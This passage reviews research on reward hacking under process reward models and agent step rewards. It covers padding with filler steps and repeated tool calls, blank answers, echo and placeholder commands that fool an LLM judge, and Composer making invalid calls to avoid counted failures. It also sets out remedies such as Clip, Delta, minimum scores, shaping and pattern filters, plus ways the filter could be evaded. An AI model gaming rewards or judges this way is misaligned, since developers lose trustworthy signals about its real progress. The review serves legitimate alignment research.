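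Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained one PRM on PRM800K's human labels and another on the same solutions without labels. To train the second, they gave a language model about thirteen solutions at a time, with a plus or minus sign after each step. The probabilities the model assigns to these signs measure how plausible a proposed set of first errors is under that model, and the PRM learns to propose plausible sets. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three policies with each PRM for up to 532 rounds of updates, using Cheng and colleagues' code.

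| Policy | Hacking with the human-labelled PRM | Hacking with the unlabelled PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | around round 30 | around round 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | before round 50 | none seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | after several hundred rounds | none seen |

The small mathematics model scored about four points higher on average across three tests when trained with the unlabelled PRM than with checked answers. So hacking isn't inevitable in a run of ordinary length, though a longer run might still have led to it. With the human-labelled PRM, the larger mathematics model collapsed much sooner than the smaller one. A capable policy can learn more from a PRM, but it may also exploit the PRM's faults sooner.

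Under the human-labelled PRM, Qwen2.5-7B ended up writing blank or nearly blank answers, while under the other PRM it wrote a single sensible first step and stopped. Gadetsky and colleagues don't know exactly why their PRM held up better. It wasn't especially good at finding errors, with an average of about 48 on ProcessBench, well below the 57.5 of the PRM that Cheng and colleagues saw hacked in every run. These two PRMs came from different base models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the results on fixed text, where a good test score was a poor guide to how a PRM would behave as a reward.

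Cheng and colleagues' remedy was to check the final answers to a tenth of the problems and add the result to the reward. In their main experiment, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3, though most of the lead over the PRM alone came from one small competition test. The remedy was less reliable in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments. With the human-labelled PRM and the same share of checked answers, at least one run each of Qwen2.5-7B and the small mathematics model still showed reward hacking.

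### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek had worked on process supervision in the paper that introduced GRPO, but by January 2025 it had dropped the method for training reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Judging whether a step was correct was also hard, because automatic labels might be poor and human labelling didn't scale. DeepSeek also reported that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the training process.

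DeepSeek instead used two rule-based rewards. One compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against tests, and the other checked the format. With these rewards alone, a far larger model than the one in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The company also used learned reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

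The report gives no measurements from the failed attempts with PRMs, and says these failures don't prove the approach unworkable. It says PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that these benefits didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale training. That argument is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and weaker for tasks with no such check.

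Researchers have since worked on each of DeepSeek's complaints. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) addresses the difficulty of defining a step. It judges whole thoughts instead, using a generative PRM, which writes out its assessment. Cheng and colleagues had hoped that generative PRMs would also catch empty answers. Gadetsky and colleagues' method removes the need for labels. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the work that followed, describes PRMs that developers can update during training without step labels, which should make the PRMs harder to exploit. Many such methods still need checked final answers, however, so they don't show that a PRM can safely be the only reward.

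### Correcting the score during a search

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) try to correct a PRM's scores without retraining the PRM or the policy. They use the PRM only to guide a search. The policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps and extends the four best partial solutions. "Reward hacking" here means that the search picks a wrong step because the PRM overrates it. In one example, the PRM gives a score of 0.973 to an impossible step, which requires a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

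Song and colleagues suspect that the PRM has learned to reward features unrelated to correctness, such as stock phrases or step length, because annotators favoured steps that had them. To find these features, they train sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder represents each list as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. The researchers then compare high-scoring wrong steps with all other steps and pick out the features whose activity differs most.

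Simply switching off a suspect feature would treat its absence as normal for every step. Song and colleagues instead compute the score for each value the feature commonly takes and average the results:

adjusted score = sum over values z of (share of steps with value z) × (PRM score with the feature set to z)

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 20% of steps. A wrong step that contains it scores 0.9, but would score 0.5 with the phrase feature set to "absent". The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, whether or not the step contains the phrase.

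The adjustment raised average accuracy across three policies and two PRMs from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. On MATH, the gains were 3.3 to 3.6 points with Math-Shepherd's PRM and 2.0 to 2.5 with the Qwen PRM. A larger gain with Math-Shepherd's PRM would be expected, since Math-Shepherd's labels were much worse at locating errors and left more to correct. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores.

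However, the scores of overrated steps fell by only about 0.04 on average, which would leave the impossible condition above 0.9. A drop that small can still change the outcome of a search, where the best candidates often have nearly equal scores, but it would hardly change what a policy learns in training. The method also assumes that the chosen features are unrelated to correctness. If good solutions use a certain phrase more often than bad ones, averaging it out discards useful evidence. The list of features comes from steps written by fixed policies, so a policy trained against the adjusted score could learn to exploit a feature that isn't on the list.

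## Padding and the arithmetic of step rewards

Tiwari and colleagues used a single step score as the whole reward in their runs, either the last score or the lowest. Other training methods, such as the process-supervision version of GRPO, add the step scores together. If the scores are positive, every extra step raises the total. A policy can then increase its reward by padding (writing steps that do nothing for the task), even when the PRM's scores are reasonable.

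Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of a correct solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the right answer adds an outcome reward of 1, for a total of 3.6. A wrong solution with ten steps that each score 0.7 gets no outcome reward, but its total is 7.0. The wrong solution has the higher total because it has more steps, even though the PRM scored each of them below every step of the correct solution.

Giving the final result more weight only increases the padding a wrong solution needs to win. If a right answer is worth 5, the correct solution scores 7.6 and the wrong one 7.0, but an eleventh step raises the wrong one to 7.7. Subtracting 1 from every score would make each step lower the total, and the policy could then gain by stopping early.

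In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a policy learned to pad its solutions with extra steps. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using step scores from a PRM of the same size and a reward for the right answer five times as large as a perfect step score. The policy's solutions grew longer and were split into more and more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one solution to a problem about the tenth term of a number sequence, the step scores added up to more than 140. A step consisting of the word "nothing" scored only 0.13, but 39 such steps would add up to more than the reward for a right answer.

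### Padding with tool calls

Agents can also pad with actions, as when a coding agent repeats a command. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, had a good reason to reward tool calls. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent was supposed to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, but its early programs kept failing, and it soon went back to reasoning in text. They therefore added

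tool-call reward = min(1, 0.1 × number of valid tool calls)

to an outcome reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Without the cap, a failed attempt with 21 calls would earn 1.1, more than a success with no calls. With the cap, a failure can earn at most 0 and a success earns at least 1, leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting.

The cap ensures that successes earn more than failures, but a success with ten tool calls still earns twice as much as one with none. When the tool-call reward stayed at full strength, the agent spent so many turns on tools that it ran out of room to submit a final answer, and accuracy fell. Qin and colleagues therefore reduce this reward to zero over the first 200 training steps.

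The effect of rewarding tool calls also depended on the agent. In the household game, Qin and colleagues trained agents with GRPO while replaying the agents' past successes. Adding the tool-call reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 77.3% to 88.9%, but lowered a 7-billion-parameter agent's from 90.6% to 85.2%. The larger agent may have needed less encouragement to explore.

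A reward with a fixed maximum can encourage padding too. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools such as calendars, bank accounts and shopping carts. Part of the reward was coverage, the share of the calls in a reference solution that the agent also made, in a workable order. Coverage can't exceed 1, but an extra call never lowers it and may match one in the reference solution, so an agent does best by trying many calls.

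Their remedy is a budget. If the reference solution has *n* calls, the budget *B* is *n* plus half of *n*, rounded up, and the agent pays for any calls beyond it:

penalty = −0.5 × (calls made − B) / B

For a task with four reference calls, the budget is six. An agent that makes ten calls receives a penalty of −0.33, which weighting reduces to −0.05. Matching one more reference call adds 0.125 through coverage, so the four surplus calls can still raise the total reward if one of them produces that match. The reward also includes the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution, which discourages surplus calls to other tools but not repeated calls to the right one.

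Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent without the penalty, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 29.0 to 25.0. With a penalty but no slack in the budget, it scored 22.4. This suggests that penalizing an agent for every call beyond the minimum can do more harm than letting it pad, since some extra calls gather information. But the evidence is weak, because the same score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers changed only the model that wrote the training data, and they regard that difference as noise. Setting the budget also requires a reference solution, which many agent tasks don't have.

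### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop step scores from piling up. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped score = min(score − η, 0)

With η at 0.8, the three steps of the correct solution in the example all get 0, and its total is 1. Each of the wrong solution's ten steps gets −0.1, so its total is −1.0, and an eleventh step would lower it further. No step can get a positive reward, so padding never raises the total.

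However, Clip can encourage the opposite fault. A correct solution with twelve steps at 0.7 would total −0.2, less than the total for a one-step wrong guess that the PRM scored 0.8. Gao and colleagues gave correct answers more weight, which makes this unlikely, but a hard task with many uncertain steps would need a lower threshold or a still larger outcome reward.

The second method, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets nothing from the PRM and the one before it keeps its full score. The correct solution's step rewards become 0.1, 0.8 and 0, for a total of 1.9 with the outcome. The wrong solution gets eight zeros, then 0.7 and 0, for a total of 0.7. Neighbouring scores cancel, so the total is always

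first step's score + outcome reward

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a wrong solution can't total more than 1 and a correct one can't total less.

During training, each step's credit includes the rewards that follow it. Under Delta, this credit equals the step's own score plus the outcome reward. A useless step that the PRM scores highly still receives that score, but it no longer adds to the credit of earlier steps.

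The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the MATH test problems. All the trained versions had a reward for right answers.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Accuracy, % |
|---|---:|
| None, before training | 24.9 |
| None | 30.6 |
| Raw step scores, after 1 pass through the data | 11.2 |
| Normalised step scores, after 2 passes | 29.7 |
| Normalised step scores, after 5 passes | 12.4 |
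| Clip | 30.3 |
| Delta | 30.7 |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4 |

Training on raw step scores made the policy far worse. Normalising the scores, which makes below-average steps negative, only delayed the decline. This is expected, because the policy can still collect reward from any number of above-average steps.

Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but the PRM then added little. Across six policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combined method changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the outcome reward alone. When the policies sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token, the gains were consistent, at 0.4 to 1.8 points, but small given the resources needed to train and run a PRM.

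Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies on a correct solution they had padded with useless steps or repetitions. One subtracted a penalty for each step, and the other divided the sum of the step scores by the number of steps. Both could still rate a padded version above the original. Averaging does not reward length itself, but high-scoring filler can offset a bad step's low score. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 average 0.67, and adding seven filler steps at 0.95 raises the average to about 0.87.

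### The lowest score

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of step rewards with the minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. With the outcome reward included, the correct solution in the example totals 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and the wrong one 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. Adding an eleventh step at 0.7 to the wrong solution would not change its total.

Their method also changes which steps get the credit. The worst step and those before it receive the minimum score, and the steps after it receive nothing. To fit this into ordinary training code, which adds rewards up, they rescale the scores:

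new score of step i = score i × exp(−score i / T) / (sum of exp(−score j / T) over all steps)

When T is close to zero, this leaves the lowest score unchanged and turns the others into zero. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the correct solution gets 0.84 from its step scores instead of exactly 0.8, and the wrong one gets 0.7.

This soft version is a weighted average, so it is slightly vulnerable to padding. If a solution's worst step scores 0.5, fifty filler steps at 0.9 would lift its value to about 0.69, whereas a true minimum would stay at 0.5.

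One of Cheng and colleagues' training examples shows how the sum misleads a policy. The policy answered a problem about rotating a complex number with three planning steps and a six-step solution that contained errors. Their PRM could give negative scores, so the flawed steps lowered the total. Adding up the scores from each step onward gave the planning steps positive credit, between 0.82 and 2.54, and all six solution steps negative credit. This would teach the policy to plan without ever solving the problem. Using the minimum instead of the sum gave all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

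With the sum of step rewards, training collapsed at step 25, even when the researchers added checked answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the average score on five tests had dropped to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Policies trained this way with PRM scores needed about 30% as many training steps as a policy with only checked answers to reach the same accuracy on one test.

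Taking the minimum step reward removes the reward for length but can favour brevity. In Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run, the policy stopped after an opening sentence. In another version of Cheng and colleagues' method, the baseline subtracted an average step reward once for every step. This penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step.

Padding also returned in a different form in a run that used the minimum and some checked answers but doubled the weight of the PRM scores. From step 361, some correct responses became very long and repetitive. They passed the check because it covered only the final answer, so training reinforced the repetition, and accuracy collapsed by step 365. Giving such responses no reward hardly helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

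### Rewards that cancel over a whole attempt

All these methods let the PRM affect an attempt's total. Another approach is to design the step rewards so that they can't change which policy is best. The classic way of doing this is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It assigns each state a number, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

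step reward = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

In the household game, the potential could be the estimated chance of success, as in AgentPRM's reference advantage. With γ = 1, putting the mug back then subtracts exactly the reward that picking it up added, so repeating the cycle adds no net reward.

If the potential is zero once the attempt has ended, the changes in potential add up to the negative of the starting potential. Suppose both solutions in the running example start at 0.5 and use the PRM scores as later potentials. The correct solution's total reward is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the wrong solution's is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The totals differ by 1, which is the difference in outcome reward, however many steps either solution has.

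Delta also uses differences between scores as rewards, but after the other scores cancel, the first step's score remains, and the policy can influence it. The starting potential, by contrast, depends only on the task, so it is the same for every attempt.

Potentials work well with a PRM that estimates the chance of success. They are less useful with a PRM that marks steps right or wrong, because a run of correct steps has the same score throughout and so gets no reward.

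Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two more general methods. The simpler one, a form of generalized reward matching (GRM), subtracts the attempt's average step score from each of its step scores:

new score = score − average score in the attempt

The correct solution's average is about 0.867, so its new scores are +0.033, −0.067 and +0.033, which sum to zero. The wrong solution's average is 0.7, and all its new scores are zero. The totals are therefore 1 and 0.

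If an attempt has *n* steps and its scores add up to *S*, the average score is *S*/*n*. Subtracting this average from each step's score removes *n* × *S*/*n* = *S* in total, so the new scores add up to zero and only the outcome reward is left. This works for any attempt if the discount factor is 1. With a smaller discount factor, the scores no longer cancel exactly.

The PRM can now affect only how credit is divided within an attempt. If training gives every token the attempt's total, as GRPO does with an outcome reward, the PRM has no effect. If each step instead gets the rewards from that point onward, the PRM does affect training, but padding can also earn credit. Suppose an agent has taken four steps that each scored 0.5. Finishing the task correctly with one more such step earns 1.0 from there on. Adding eight useless steps that each score 0.9 and then failing earns about 1.07, because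 those steps score above the attempt's average. The first four steps together lose the same 1.07, so the attempt's total is still zero, but from the fifth step onward padding earns more than finishing the task.

The average is a problem because it includes steps the agent hasn't taken yet. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an earlier method's guarantee held only if a step's shaping reward didn't depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues' version drops a condition of this kind and still preserves the policy with the highest expected total reward. Even with this guarantee, a training algorithm that uses partial totals could still reinforce the wrong steps during training.

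### Correcting only the attempts that need it

The second method Forbes and colleagues adapt is action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS). It changes the PRM's scores only when they would rank a wrong attempt equal to or above a correct one. At each point in an attempt, it compares the sum of the remaining step scores with the largest total the agent has obtained from that point. It raises the scores of a correct attempt that falls short of this benchmark and lowers those of a wrong attempt that would otherwise win.

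In the running example, the wrong solution has the largest total of step scores, 7.0. ADOPS therefore adds 4.4 to the correct solution's 2.6. With the outcome included, the correct solution then totals 8.0, while the wrong solution stays at 7.0. If the benchmark came only from correct attempts, the correct solution would still score higher, because it would stay at 3.6 and the wrong one would drop to just below that.

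ADOPS grew out of work on games, where developers reward agents for exploring. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Earlier potential-based corrections preserved the best policy in theory but did no better there than training without shaping, so preserving the best policy evidently doesn't ensure that training will find it. ADOPS kept the benefit of the exploration reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it outperformed other optimality-preserving methods in a difficult environment.

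### How often the sum picks a wrong answer

Forbes and colleagues tested these corrections on the data behind *VersaPRM*, about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each line of reasoning has a label of +1 or −1. For each question, they found the stored solutions with the highest total under each reward. The figures are percentages of all solutions.

| Reward | Correct and ranked best | Correct but not best | Wrong but ranked best | Wrong and not best |
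|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain sum | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

The 3.2% for the plain sum looks small because few solutions ranked best, but about 30% of those that did were wrong. The 44.8% makes the problem look worse than it is because it includes correct solutions that lost only to another correct solution with more positive steps.

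Delta has a higher share of wrong solutions at the top, 13.5%, but it also produces many ties. About 21% of its top-ranked solutions were wrong, fewer than with the plain sum. The −1 and +1 labels also put Delta at a disadvantage, because a correct solution whose first step is bad totals 0, while a wrong one whose first step is good totals 1. A wrong solution couldn't outscore a correct one this way in Gao and colleagues' training runs, because their scores ran from 0 to 1 and a right answer was worth 5.

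Many of the 13.5% may not have outranked a correct solution. If they had, more than the 0.6% of correct solutions in the table would have missed the top rank. More likely, some questions had no correct solution in the data, so a wrong one ranked first by default. GRM gives every solution to such a question a total of zero, and Forbes and colleagues seem to have counted only positive totals as best.

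The zeros for GRM follow from the arithmetic and would appear with any data set. The analysis is useful mainly for showing how often a plain sum would reward the wrong solution. Forbes and colleagues ranked stored solutions and didn't train a policy, so they didn't measure whether either correction helps a model learn.

Their version of ADOPS would also need changes for agents, because it assumes that the same step always leads to the same next state. That is true of plain text generation, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, but an agent can send the same search query twice and get different pages, or ask two customers the same question and get different answers. Two attempts with identical actions may then have different outcomes, and a correction based on comparing them would treat luck as skill. Subtracting the average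 doesn't have this problem, because the scores within a finished attempt cancel out regardless of what the environment did.

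## Coding agents and a filter on single tool calls

Subtracting an attempt's average score limits the reward an agent can get from padding, but it doesn't distinguish empty steps from useful ones. Per-step filters are meant to make that distinction. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) used one to train agents that repair software and carry out command-line tasks. An agent trained without the filter learned to issue commands that did no work but helped to satisfy an LLM judge.

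### Three rewards for each step

In a software-repair task, the agent gets a bug report and a copy of the code, and it succeeds if its changes pass a set of tests. It explores the code, writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing the bug, fixing it and checking the fix, and then carries out the plan. A larger language model translates the plan into Lean, the formal language that *LeanPRM* used for proofs, and specifies what must be true at the end of each stage. Another language-model call assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage.

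Every step then has three scores. The outcome reward is +1 if the attempt passes the tests and −1 if it fails. The stage reward is +1 if the step's stage met its conditions and −1 if it didn't. The tool-call penalty is −1 if the step matches one of six patterns of empty activity, and 0 otherwise.

For the tool-call penalty, short Lean and Python programs parse each command and test it against the patterns, which is close to the proof checking that the method's name suggests. For the stage reward, programs check only the conditions that can be settled directly from the record. An LLM judge decides the rest, such as whether a script reproduces the reported bug or whether a change addresses its cause. Lean then combines the answers into a verdict. Lean guarantees that the verdict follows from the answers, but the answers themselves can be wrong. Errors can also enter when language models translate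 the plan and divide the attempt into stages, and Lean doesn't check those steps either.

To estimate these errors, Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review 1,200 attempts from training. It found faults in 8.0% of the translated conditions, 6.2% of the assignments of steps to stages and 4.8% of the stage verdicts. The researchers checked a sample of 180 reviews and found one mistake. Wrong verdicts most often occurred when the evidence for a stage exceeded the judge's input limit, so the judge ruled on only part of the evidence.

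Stage verdicts that are wrong one time in twenty compare well with step labels from people and models elsewhere. But, as with the mathematics PRMs, a low error rate doesn't guarantee that the judge will stay reliable when used as a reward. The risk may be especially high for software tasks. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which introduced the verification system, asked GPT-5.5 to judge the quality of workflows. The model's verdicts largely agreed with the Lean checks on tasks about understanding papers, but on software tasks they agreed only weakly with the checks and with how well the workflows performed.

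### Commands that do no work

Some stages require the agent to try a fix, test it and try again. An agent can imitate this by running the same test several times without changing any code, and the judge may accept the reruns as retries. In the run without the filter, the policy also used `echo`, a command that prints the text that follows it, and repeated commands that only read files or served as placeholders. The judge was instructed not to treat a statement that tests passed as evidence that they ran, but this didn't prevent the problem.

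The filter flags six patterns:

| Pattern | What the filter flags |
|---|---|
| Consecutive repetition | The third run in a row of the same command |
| No operation | Commands that only wait or exit |
| Constant output | Shell commands that only print fixed text |
| Print-only script | A program that only prints fixed text |
| No action | A step without a tool call, unless it is the last step |
| No progress | Running a command again in the same stage without changing anything in between |

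An agent can't use a persuasive explanation to get past these rules, as it might with a judge, because the programs check the command's structure and ignore the explanation.

Wang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.5-9B on software repair for 30 steps, with and without the filter. They tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from Python projects. The model solved 44.0% of the issues before this training, 49.4% after training without the filter, and 56.0% after training with it. The filter accounts for more than half of the total gain.

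The agent trained without the filter issued 66.8% more repeated commands of the kind the filter catches than the untrained model. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the filter, which issued almost no such repeats. These repeats filled the agent's limited context and made its responses longer without helping it solve tasks.

The gap between the two agents is 33 of the 500 tasks, about twice the standard error for two independent samples of this size, so chance in the test alone probably doesn't explain it. Random variation in training might still explain it, since the researchers report no repeated training runs that would rule this out. Results in this setting can change a lot within a few training steps. An agent trained on the outcome reward alone improved for 15 steps and was back near its starting level by step 20.

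Wang and colleagues also don't report the stage rewards in the two ablation runs. A rising stage reward alongside weak task results would be the clearest sign that the extra commands were fooling the judge. Repetition can increase without earning any reward. When the web-development agents in *WebCoder* (2026) were trained, repeated tool calls became more common while the reward was falling, and dropped to 0.86% of calls as it recovered. A fooled judge is still a plausible explanation for *Lean4AgenticRL*, since the researchers saw the agent use echo and placeholder commands, which have little other purpose.

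The collapse of the outcome-only agent is weaker evidence that software agents need process rewards. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) argues that outcome-only training often does badly because of how developers run it, for example with too few attempts per task or with attempts from an outdated version of the policy. The comparison in *Lean4AgenticRL* used smaller batches than the main training, which had 32 attempts per task. This objection doesn't affect the test of the filter, because both agents in that test had the same settings apart from the penalty.

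### How the scores combine

Before the penalty, the reward for a step is

successful attempt: 1 + 0.5 × stage reward

failed attempt: −1 + 0.2 × stage reward

If the filter flags the step, its reward drops to −1, or stays where it is if it was already lower. The possible values are:

| Attempt | Stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Successful | Completed | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Successful | Not completed | 0.5 | −1.0 |
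| Failed | Completed | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Failed | Not completed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful attempt always scores at least 0.5, and no step in a failed attempt scores more than −0.8. Stage rewards therefore can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one, even if the judge wrongly approves every stage of the failed attempt. Taking extra steps can't close the gap either, because training doesn't sum the step rewards. It applies GRPO's comparison to single steps, scoring each against the steps other attempts took in the same kind of stage, and then averages over the steps in the stage.

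A flagged call in a successful attempt can score lower than a step from a failed attempt. For example, an echo command in a successful attempt scores −1, while an ordinary step in a completed stage of a failed attempt scores −0.8. This is intended, since the echo command contributed nothing to the success.

However, the penalty for a flagged call depends on where it occurs. It is 2.5 in a completed stage of a successful attempt and 0.2 in a completed stage of a failed one. There is no extra penalty in an unfinished stage of a failed attempt.

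### When the process rewards apply

Wang and colleagues use the stage rewards and the penalty only for tasks where either none or at least 75% of the attempts succeeded. Otherwise, every step gets the outcome of its attempt, +1 or −1. With 32 attempts, the process rewards are therefore not used when 1 to 23 succeed. In those cases, training reinforces an echo command in a successful attempt as much as a useful step in the same stage.

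The researchers reason that the outcome reward already gives a fairly stable signal when results are mixed, and that using the process rewards less often gives the policy fewer chances to exploit them. When every attempt fails, the outcome reward gives no signal, so the ranking depends entirely on the process rewards, and therefore largely on the judge. The same is true when every attempt succeeds, but a mistaken stage reward does less harm then because the agent has solved the task.

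The *regex-chess* task shows what the stage rewards can add when all attempts fail. The agent has to write a list of text substitutions that turns any chess position into all the legal positions after White's next move. The researchers scored one attempt by each of four versions of their 27-billion-parameter agent, ranging from before training to the end of it. In order, the versions completed 2 of 8 stages, 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and 5 of 5. Only the last attempt solved the task, so the first three received the same outcome reward, although the first passed one of the four tests and the third passed two.

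This example also shows that a judge can approve a stage without real progress on the task. The untrained agent's list turned every position into an empty line, but the judge still approved one stage in two of three evaluations because the file was within the size limit. The agent's own plan had named that limit as the stage's checkpoint. An agent could therefore complete more stages by setting itself easier ones, and the number of stages in the example did shrink from eight to five. The training method removes the direct incentive to do this by giving planning steps only the outcome reward. Wang and colleagues picked the example after training, so it doesn't show how often stage rewards track real progress.

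### A flagged call can still gain

Under the published formula, the small penalty in failed attempts leaves a gap. Suppose all the attempts at a task fail, and they contain ten steps in the same kind of stage. Eight belong to unfinished stages and score −1.2. The other two, an ordinary step and an echo command, belong to a stage that the judge wrongly approves because of the echo.

Without the filter, both of those steps would score −0.8. The mean would be −1.12 and the standard deviation 0.16, giving the echo command an advantage of +2.0. With the filter, the echo command scores −1, the mean becomes −1.14 and the standard deviation about 0.13. The command's advantage is still about +1.1, so training would make it more probable even though the filter caught it.

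A flagged call loses probability only if its reward is below the average for its kind of stage. That is nearly certain on tasks that the agent usually solves, where ordinary steps mostly score 0.5 or 1.5. Training on these tasks may be the main reason that empty commands almost disappeared in the experiment. A flagged call would be more likely to score at or above the average in training on very hard tasks, where most groups fail completely. Setting the reward of every flagged call below −1.2 would prevent this.

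Another solution is to apply the penalty after the comparison. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter coding agent. When a message contains an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning, the method replaces the advantage of that message's tokens with −5. Training then makes the message less likely, even if its own attempt succeeded and regardless of how the other attempts did.

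When their agent fails a task, it receives the failed changes and the test results and makes a second attempt. Normally each attempt keeps its own outcome reward, but in one variant a successful second attempt also earned a reward for the failed first one. Training remained workable with the penalty in place. When the researchers removed the penalty from this variant, the success rate during training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three steps.

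The collapse happened in a single run with a reward that already credited failed attempts. Liufu and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what the penalty contributes to their normal method. Their filter also has a different purpose, since it catches broken calls and would let a well-formed echo command through.

### Why developers use only penalties

The filter gives each step a reward of at most 0, so, as with Clip, an agent can't collect reward from it by adding steps. Positive rewards for useful-looking steps lack this protection. *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford student project by Wheeler and Lofwall, demonstrated the problem on a small scale. They trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to choose the next action for a fixed code-writing model. When the controller was trained with a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps,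 31% of its actions were test runs, compared with 8% for a controller whose reward took costs into account. The share of decisions to stop fell from 19% to 4%, and the system solved none of the held-out problems in any of five training runs. The repeated runs make this result more reliable than the ablation in *Lean4AgenticRL*, though the controller is far simpler than a language-model agent.

Positive rewards can also be useless even when they don't invite exploitation. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a customer-service agent for an airline. Their first set of step rewards included +0.3 for looking something up, +0.1 for changing a record in a way the reference solution didn't call for, and −0.2 for a duplicate call. The agent solved 54% of the test tasks, while one trained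 on outcomes alone solved 68%.

The researchers examined 5,952 attempts and found that lookups were equally common in successes and failures, so rewarding them gave the agent no useful information. They cut that reward to zero and replaced the reward for unneeded changes with a penalty. With these and other corrections, the agent reached 69.5%, about the same as when only outcomes were rewarded. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the original 14-point gap to a difference in learning rate, so the gap exaggerates the harm from the step rewards.

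An agent can avoid a penalty by doing less. *S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model that reasons about scientific images, reports that an early tool-use score was perfect when the model made no tool calls, so the policy learned never to use its tools. In *ASTRA* (2026), a reward based only on the precision of an agent's tool calls made its attempts much shorter, while one based only on how much of the task it covered made them longer until training collapsed. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, the outcome and stage rewards discourage doing less, because an agent that does nothing fails the tests. The rule against steps without a tool call blocks one easy way to avoid the other rules.

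Leaving bad steps out of training instead of penalising them can teach a model to produce them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case of this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real customer use, and at first it discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, since the failure would never count against it. Cursor solved the problem by counting the invalid calls as negative examples.

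The same model later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A pattern filter would probably have missed this behavior, since asking a question is often the right thing to do.

Leaving steps out of training works better when the policy can't influence the data. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trained a model to imitate recorded attempts at software repair, but not the steps that had led to error messages. The model still saw those steps as context, so it could learn how to recover from them. Excluding them as training targets improved performance by more than 2 points. The recorded attempts don't change in response to training, so the model can't learn to put its failures in the excluded steps, as Composer did.

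### What a list of patterns misses

Wang and colleagues report almost no empty commands after training with the filter, but they counted only the patterns on their list, so they would have missed any other kind. For example, the filter lets an agent rerun a test once it has changed something, so the agent could add a blank line to a file between runs. It could also avoid the filter by reading a different irrelevant file each time.

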